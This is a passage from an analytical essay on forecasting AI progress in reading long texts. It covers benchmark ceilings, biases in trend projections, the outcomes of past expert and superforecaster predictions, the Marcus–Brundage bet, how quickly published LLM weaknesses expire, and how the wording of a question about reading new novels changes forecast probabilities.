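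Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling that no model can exceed, however large it is. The paper defines the ceiling as

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the right answer before the model receives any input, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of it that the input removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely at first and the text rules out six. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so $R^*$ is 2/3.

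More context can close part of the remaining gap. For example, if a model has only one chapter of a novel, the rest may settle a question about a character's motive. Another part of the gap comes from matters of taste, such as whether an ending is satisfying, which extra text can't settle. A forecaster should therefore expect search software or longer context windows to raise the highest achievable score on some questions but not others.

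$R^*$ can't simply replace the ceiling $c$ in a logit projection, because it measures information, not accuracy. In the example, $R^*$ is 67%, but a perfect reader must choose between two equally likely answers, so it is right only half the time.

The evidence from benchmarks is suggestive at best. Using the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues, Majumdar points out that the best scores on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, are close together but well below 100%. Majumdar attributes this to ambiguous questions, but wrong reference answers or a leaderboard that developers have abandoned would produce the same pattern.

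Majumdar also derives a formula in which the scarcer of two resources, training data or model size, limits how low the loss can go. The formula depends on mathematical assumptions about how tasks are structured, which the paper does not test directly on reading. If the formula is right, developers who run short of new text would gain little from larger models, and a projection based on compute alone would overestimate the pace of progress.

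### How projections go wrong

A one-off change can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on when it happens. If it raises scores during the period used to measure the trend, the forecaster mistakes it for steady progress and expects the next milestone too early. If it raises scores after the forecast, the milestone arrives sooner than expected. In the table, "too fast" means the forecast date was too early.

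| Change | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Test set: faulty items removed | too fast | too slow |
| Test set: harder items added | too slow | too fast |
| Test procedure: more help for the model | too fast | too slow |
| Reporting: developers begin to publish only their best results | too fast | too slow |
| Reporting: developers stop entering a test | too slow | too fast |
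| New method: a one-off gain | too fast | too slow |

Correcting a test set can have a large effect. Suppose the 70% in the first example came from a test with 6.5% faulty items, on which the system matched the answer key a quarter of the time, and the 80% came from a version without those items. The older system would have scored about 73% on the corrected version, so the real gain was 7 points instead of 10. This raises the projected wait for 90% from 1.5 years to 2.1.

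Test procedures change more often than test sets, and less visibly. On XL-DocBench, GPT-5.4 scored almost 7 points higher with search software than without it. If one year's models were tested without the software and the next year's with it, anyone comparing their scores would mistake the software's effect for progress in the models. Rerunning the older models with the new procedure removes the problem.

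If developers publish only their best results, a forecast based on them may predict the next published record well but overestimate how soon an independent tester would measure the same score. If developers stop entering a test, as they did with SuperGLUE, the record stays flat while models keep improving, so a forecast that extends the flat line will underestimate new models.

New methods are the hardest to allow for, since nobody knows when the next one will come. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends the trend on a general scale of ability by three years and predicts a gain twice as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But it warns that reasoning models may already have changed the trend. The limits that Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated can help detect such a change. About 2% of new models should exceed the limit for their compute, so if 10% do, the old limits are out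 of date.

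## Making a forecast and checking past ones

Researchers and professional forecasters have often underestimated how fast scores on language tests would rise. But most of the forecasts with known outcomes concern exams or writing, so only part of this record applies to reading. New forecasts also need carefully worded questions, because seemingly minor changes in wording can move the probability from under 1% to almost 80%.

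### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published forecasts of several benchmark scores. He had commissioned them from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. A year later he added his own forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests.

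Two other projects dealt more directly with abilities. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. In 2016 and 2021, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked small groups of computer scientists which questions on its adult literacy test AI could answer.

| Question | Forecast by | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | Hypermind, August 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
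| Best MMLU score by June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | a range of scores | 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his range |
| Best MMLU score by June 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | experts gave the actual result a 25% chance, superforecasters 7.2% | higher than most expected |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test, by June 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | experts gave the actual result a 43.5% chance, superforecasters 20.1% | higher than most expected |
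| Translation as good as a fluent amateur's | AI Impacts, 2016 | 2024 | roughly on time for major languages |
| A school history essay that earns a high grade | AI Impacts, 2016 | 2026 | about 2023 |
| All questions on the OECD's literacy test | OECD experts, 2021 | by 2026 | not yet settled |

The Hypermind forecasters underestimated the first year's results by 10 points. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that they had thought scores that high very unlikely, and admits that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

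Forecasters may have missed the MMLU result partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. In the comments on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster saw perhaps a 40% chance that their 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if they could have entered a wider range. They were fairly sure their interval would still have missed the result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which the best score reached 50.3%.

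Steinhardt's own forecasts did better. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the 2023 result was at his 66th percentile for MMLU and his 41st for MATH. He had therefore given an MMLU score at least that high about a one-in-three chance, so the result was a little surprising but well within his range. He had seen the first forecasts fail before making these, which probably helped. Two results are too few to show that he is well calibrated, meaning that things he gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

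QuALITY is the most useful case for reading. It asks multiple-choice questions about articles and stories of about 5,000 tokens, far shorter than a novel but much longer than a SQuAD paragraph. The experts gave the actual result a 43.5% chance, so their forecast was better here than on the exam. The superforecasters were further off on both. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts in its later surveys also tend to underestimate benchmark progress. A forecaster who relies on expert opinion should therefore allow for faster progress than the experts expect, though the evidence supports a smaller correction for reading than for exams.

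A forecast is harder to check when it is about an ability instead of a score. The essay milestone in the AI Impacts survey required an essay that would earn a high grade in a high-school history class and pass a plagiarism detector. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, so the milestone arrived about three years early. But it is a writing milestone, and a model can write a good essay on a familiar subject without reading anything new.

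Another milestone in the survey, closer to reading, was for AI to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single document available in both that language and a known one. The researchers expected this in the early 2030s. The Kalamang experiments test something similar, but they also gave models a grammar book or a word list, so they can't show whether the forecast is right.

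The OECD's experts judged that AI could answer about 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and about 80% in 2021, and they expected it to answer all of them by 2026. These are opinions, because nobody ran a system on the test. Current models' results on the South Korean entrance exam suggest that they would get most of the OECD's questions right. But the OECD's test also includes tables, charts and web pages, and VELD-QA shows that even the newest models make many mistakes with tables. Running several current models on the OECD's questions would show whether the forecast was right.

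A count of correct predictions can be misleading without the probabilities behind them. *Predictions*, from the annual State of AI Report, grades 69 of the report's forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Each forecast must name an event, a threshold and a deadline, which makes it easy to check. But the report grades its own forecasts, and few of them concern reading. Its 48% hit rate would mean the forecasters were overconfident if they had considered each event 80% likely, and too cautious if they had considered each one 20% likely.

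### Two open questions

#### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary bet at these odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to break even:

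$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.91$$

The odds are weaker evidence of what either man believes than this suggests. Both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charity. They also say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not doubt on Marcus's part.

One task is to read new mainstream novels, without seeing reviews of them, and reliably answer questions about plot, characters, conflicts and motives, going beyond the literal text where an ordinary reader would. This is close to the third sense of "breakthrough", reliable reading of long, new texts.

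We will learn very little about that task from the outcome of the bet. Three of the other nine tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Doing all seven remaining tasks would not be enough, so Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these three. He could therefore win or lose whether or not AI can read novels perfectly.

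Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have thought that reading a novel would be easier for AI than the bet's other tasks. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. A related question on the same page, whether AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, stood at 99%. That deadline is two years later than the bet's, but most of the gap between the forecasts must come from the other tasks. Both forecasts are almost two years old, so they may not reflect current opinion.

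The bet lets a panel of judges decide what "reliably" means. They may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They can also accept a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, as long as it could be done at modest cost. The bet suggests a limit of a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The best score on Artificial Analysis' test of long documents is 88.7%. One judge might call a system with that score reliable on hard questions, while another might object that it gets about one answer in nine wrong. A forecast for the novel task is therefore partly a forecast of how strict the judges will be.

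#### Weakly general AI

Forecasters on Metaculus also predict when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. To qualify, a single system has to hold a typed conversation well enough to pass as human, score at least 90% on a Winograd-style test such as WinoGrande, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

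The Winograd requirement is the only one that directly tests how well a system interprets sentences, and it is no longer much of an obstacle. Google's ST-MoE had scored above 90% on WinoGrande by early 2022, although a system fine-tuned for that one test could not have met the other requirements. The question may well resolve because of progress on the video game or agreement about who passed the conversation test. None of the four requirements involves a long text either, so a change in the forecast date is poor evidence about progress in reading.

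### How long findings about language models last

A forecast often starts from a published weakness, such as a finding that models overlook facts in long texts, so it helps to know how often such findings remain true. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings were published from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*.

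For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on all 20 models and fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then divided the line's value for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it is gone. They called a finding expired if the ratio was 0.2 or less.

By this measure, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger. UA.News reports that the expired findings had lasted about 16 months on average after publication. One of them, that models overcomplicate simple mathematics problems, lasted about six weeks.

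Most of the findings that no longer hold were about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Findings about preferences and habits of judgement lasted longer. For instance, models that grade texts now favour their own writing more strongly than before.

#### Findings on long texts

The finding that models have trouble with facts in the middle of a long text is out of date. It probably comes from *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 was 22 points less accurate when the relevant passage was tenth of 20 than when it came first. By that measure, the finding would count as out of date once the gap fell to 4.4 points or less. Chroma's 2025 tests found little difference between positions, which also suggests that the finding is out of date.

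Findings about combining information have lasted better. Models still do worse on two-hop questions, which require connecting two facts, and on instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, though both effects have weakened. Results on long documents fit this pattern, since finding one fact became easy well before combining many did.

#### Using the figures as a base rate

Suppose a new paper reports that the best models misjudge many claims about whole novels. Since 78% of the findings in the sample had expired or weakened, a forecaster could start by expecting this weakness to shrink too. The study is better evidence that models will improve than of when they will.

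Queen and Zou tested findings that were between about 10 months and almost four years old, so 44% is not the chance that a finding expires within a year or any other fixed period. They also chose highly cited findings. Striking failures attract citations and may also attract developers' attention. Newer models may even have trained on the published test questions, which would make a weakness seem to disappear. *The shelf life of LLM findings* is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

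The trend lines may also understate how fast the best systems are improving, because the 20 models include small ones and a forecast about the best system concerns only the strongest.

A system can still read unreliably after a weakness has expired. In 2024, GPT-4o misjudged 44.2% of the pairs of claims about novels that Karpinska and colleagues tested. That finding would expire when the error rate fell to a fifth of that level, or 8.8%, which means models would judge about 91% of the pairs correctly. Someone relying on a model to summarize a case file may need much higher accuracy.

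A forecaster should also check which models a paper tested. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 study that found doctoral students better than generative AI at certain exam questions but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 research records and found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. It also warns against dismissing a result just because the model is old. A forecaster can often rerun a few dozen of a paper's questions on a current model to check whether the result still holds.

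### A forecast question about new novels

A usable question on reliable reading might be: "By 31 December 2028, will a publicly available AI system correctly judge at least 95% of 500 pairs of true and false claims about 20 new English-language novels?" It needs some conditions:

- **Text:** Publishers first released the novels after the system's training data ended, and the system has no access to the web.
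- **Length:** Each novel has 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the system receives all of it.
- **Question writers:** People who have read the whole book write the claims, in a mixture that includes many requiring the entire book. They don't select claims by whether current models get them wrong.
- **Human comparison:** The 95% threshold represents careful individual readers.
- **Consistency:** The system gets one attempt at each claim.

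The threshold comes from the readers Karpinska and colleagues hired, who disagreed with the original labels on 4 of 152 claims. Those claims form 76 pairs, and the four disagreements could fall in two, three or four of them, so the readers got between 94.7% and 97.4% of the pairs right.

#### How each choice moves the probability

To see how much the conditions matter, take an invented forecaster. Her best guess is that the top system will judge 94% of the pairs correctly at the end of 2028, and she is 80% sure that the figure will be between about 86% and 97%. On the logit scale, this is roughly a normal distribution with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The logit of 95% is 2.94, so her probability that the system passes is

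$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2.94 - 2.75}{0.7}\right) \approx 0.39$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Another forecaster could reasonably start from a different guess. The table changes one condition at a time and leaves everything else as it was.

| Condition | Changed version | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | original question | 39% |
| Length | the system gets only the chapters with the evidence | 48% |
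| Question writers | only claims that one or two sentences can settle | 60% |
| Question writers | only claims that require the entire book | 21% |
| Human comparison | match a typical reader who gets 90% | 79% |
| Human comparison | match the majority vote of five such readers | under 1% |
| Consistency | 95% of pairs right on all 16 attempts, in four wordings | under 1% |
| Date | end of 2027 | 16% |
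| Date | end of 2029 | 67% |

The figure for length is based on the difference between Claude Opus 5.5's VELD-QA scores with the supporting pages and with the whole file. The figures for question writers are based on the gap that Karpinska and colleagues found between the easiest and hardest kinds of pairs, with half applied in each direction. That gap was measured on 2024 models and may have changed since. For the dates, the forecaster assumes that the logit rises by 0.5 a year and treats each year as equally uncertain.

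The two human comparisons involve the same people, but voting raises their score from 90% to about 99% if their mistakes are unrelated. If a forecasting question says only that AI must "match human readers", the event could therefore be likely or very unlikely, depending on which score is used.

The consistency figure is based on Humanity's First Exam, where the top models scored about 97% on single attempts but 85.8% on the strict measure. The same drop on the logit scale would lower the forecaster's best guess from 94% to about 75%. If the question required 85% on the strict measure instead of 95%, her probability would be about 17%. The drop on novels could be smaller or larger, because the exam's prompts are short and most of the errors came from images.

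The table has no row for the choice of text because the available results don't give a figure for it. Using famous old novels would raise the probability of a pass, but a pass would then no longer show that the system had read the book.

#### Disputed answers, luck and missing tests

Readers sometimes disagree about a novel for good reasons, for example about whether a narrator is lying. *AI and Its Consequences* deals with a similar problem in a question about the chess rule that a player who touches a piece has to move it. The question is whether an AI system can detect violations about as reliably as a careful person who knows the rules. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give a reasonable justification in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. A question about novels could likewise require 95% accuracy on claims that all the readers agree on and accept any well-supported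 answer on the others.

A small test also makes a lucky pass more likely. A system whose true accuracy is 94% should fail a 95% threshold, but it would pass by luck about 44% of the time on 100 pairs and about 20% of the time on 500. The chance of a lucky pass rises further if testers try several systems and count the best result.

Finally, the question should specify who will run the test and what happens if nobody does. Hiring people to read 20 new novels and write hundreds of claims is expensive, and the developers of the best systems may prefer other tests. If the question resolves as "no" without a test, and the forecaster thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will run one, her 39% forecast falls to about 20%. A bet can avoid this by letting judges decide what a system could have done, as Marcus and Brundage do, but then the forecaster also has to predict what the judges will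 decide.
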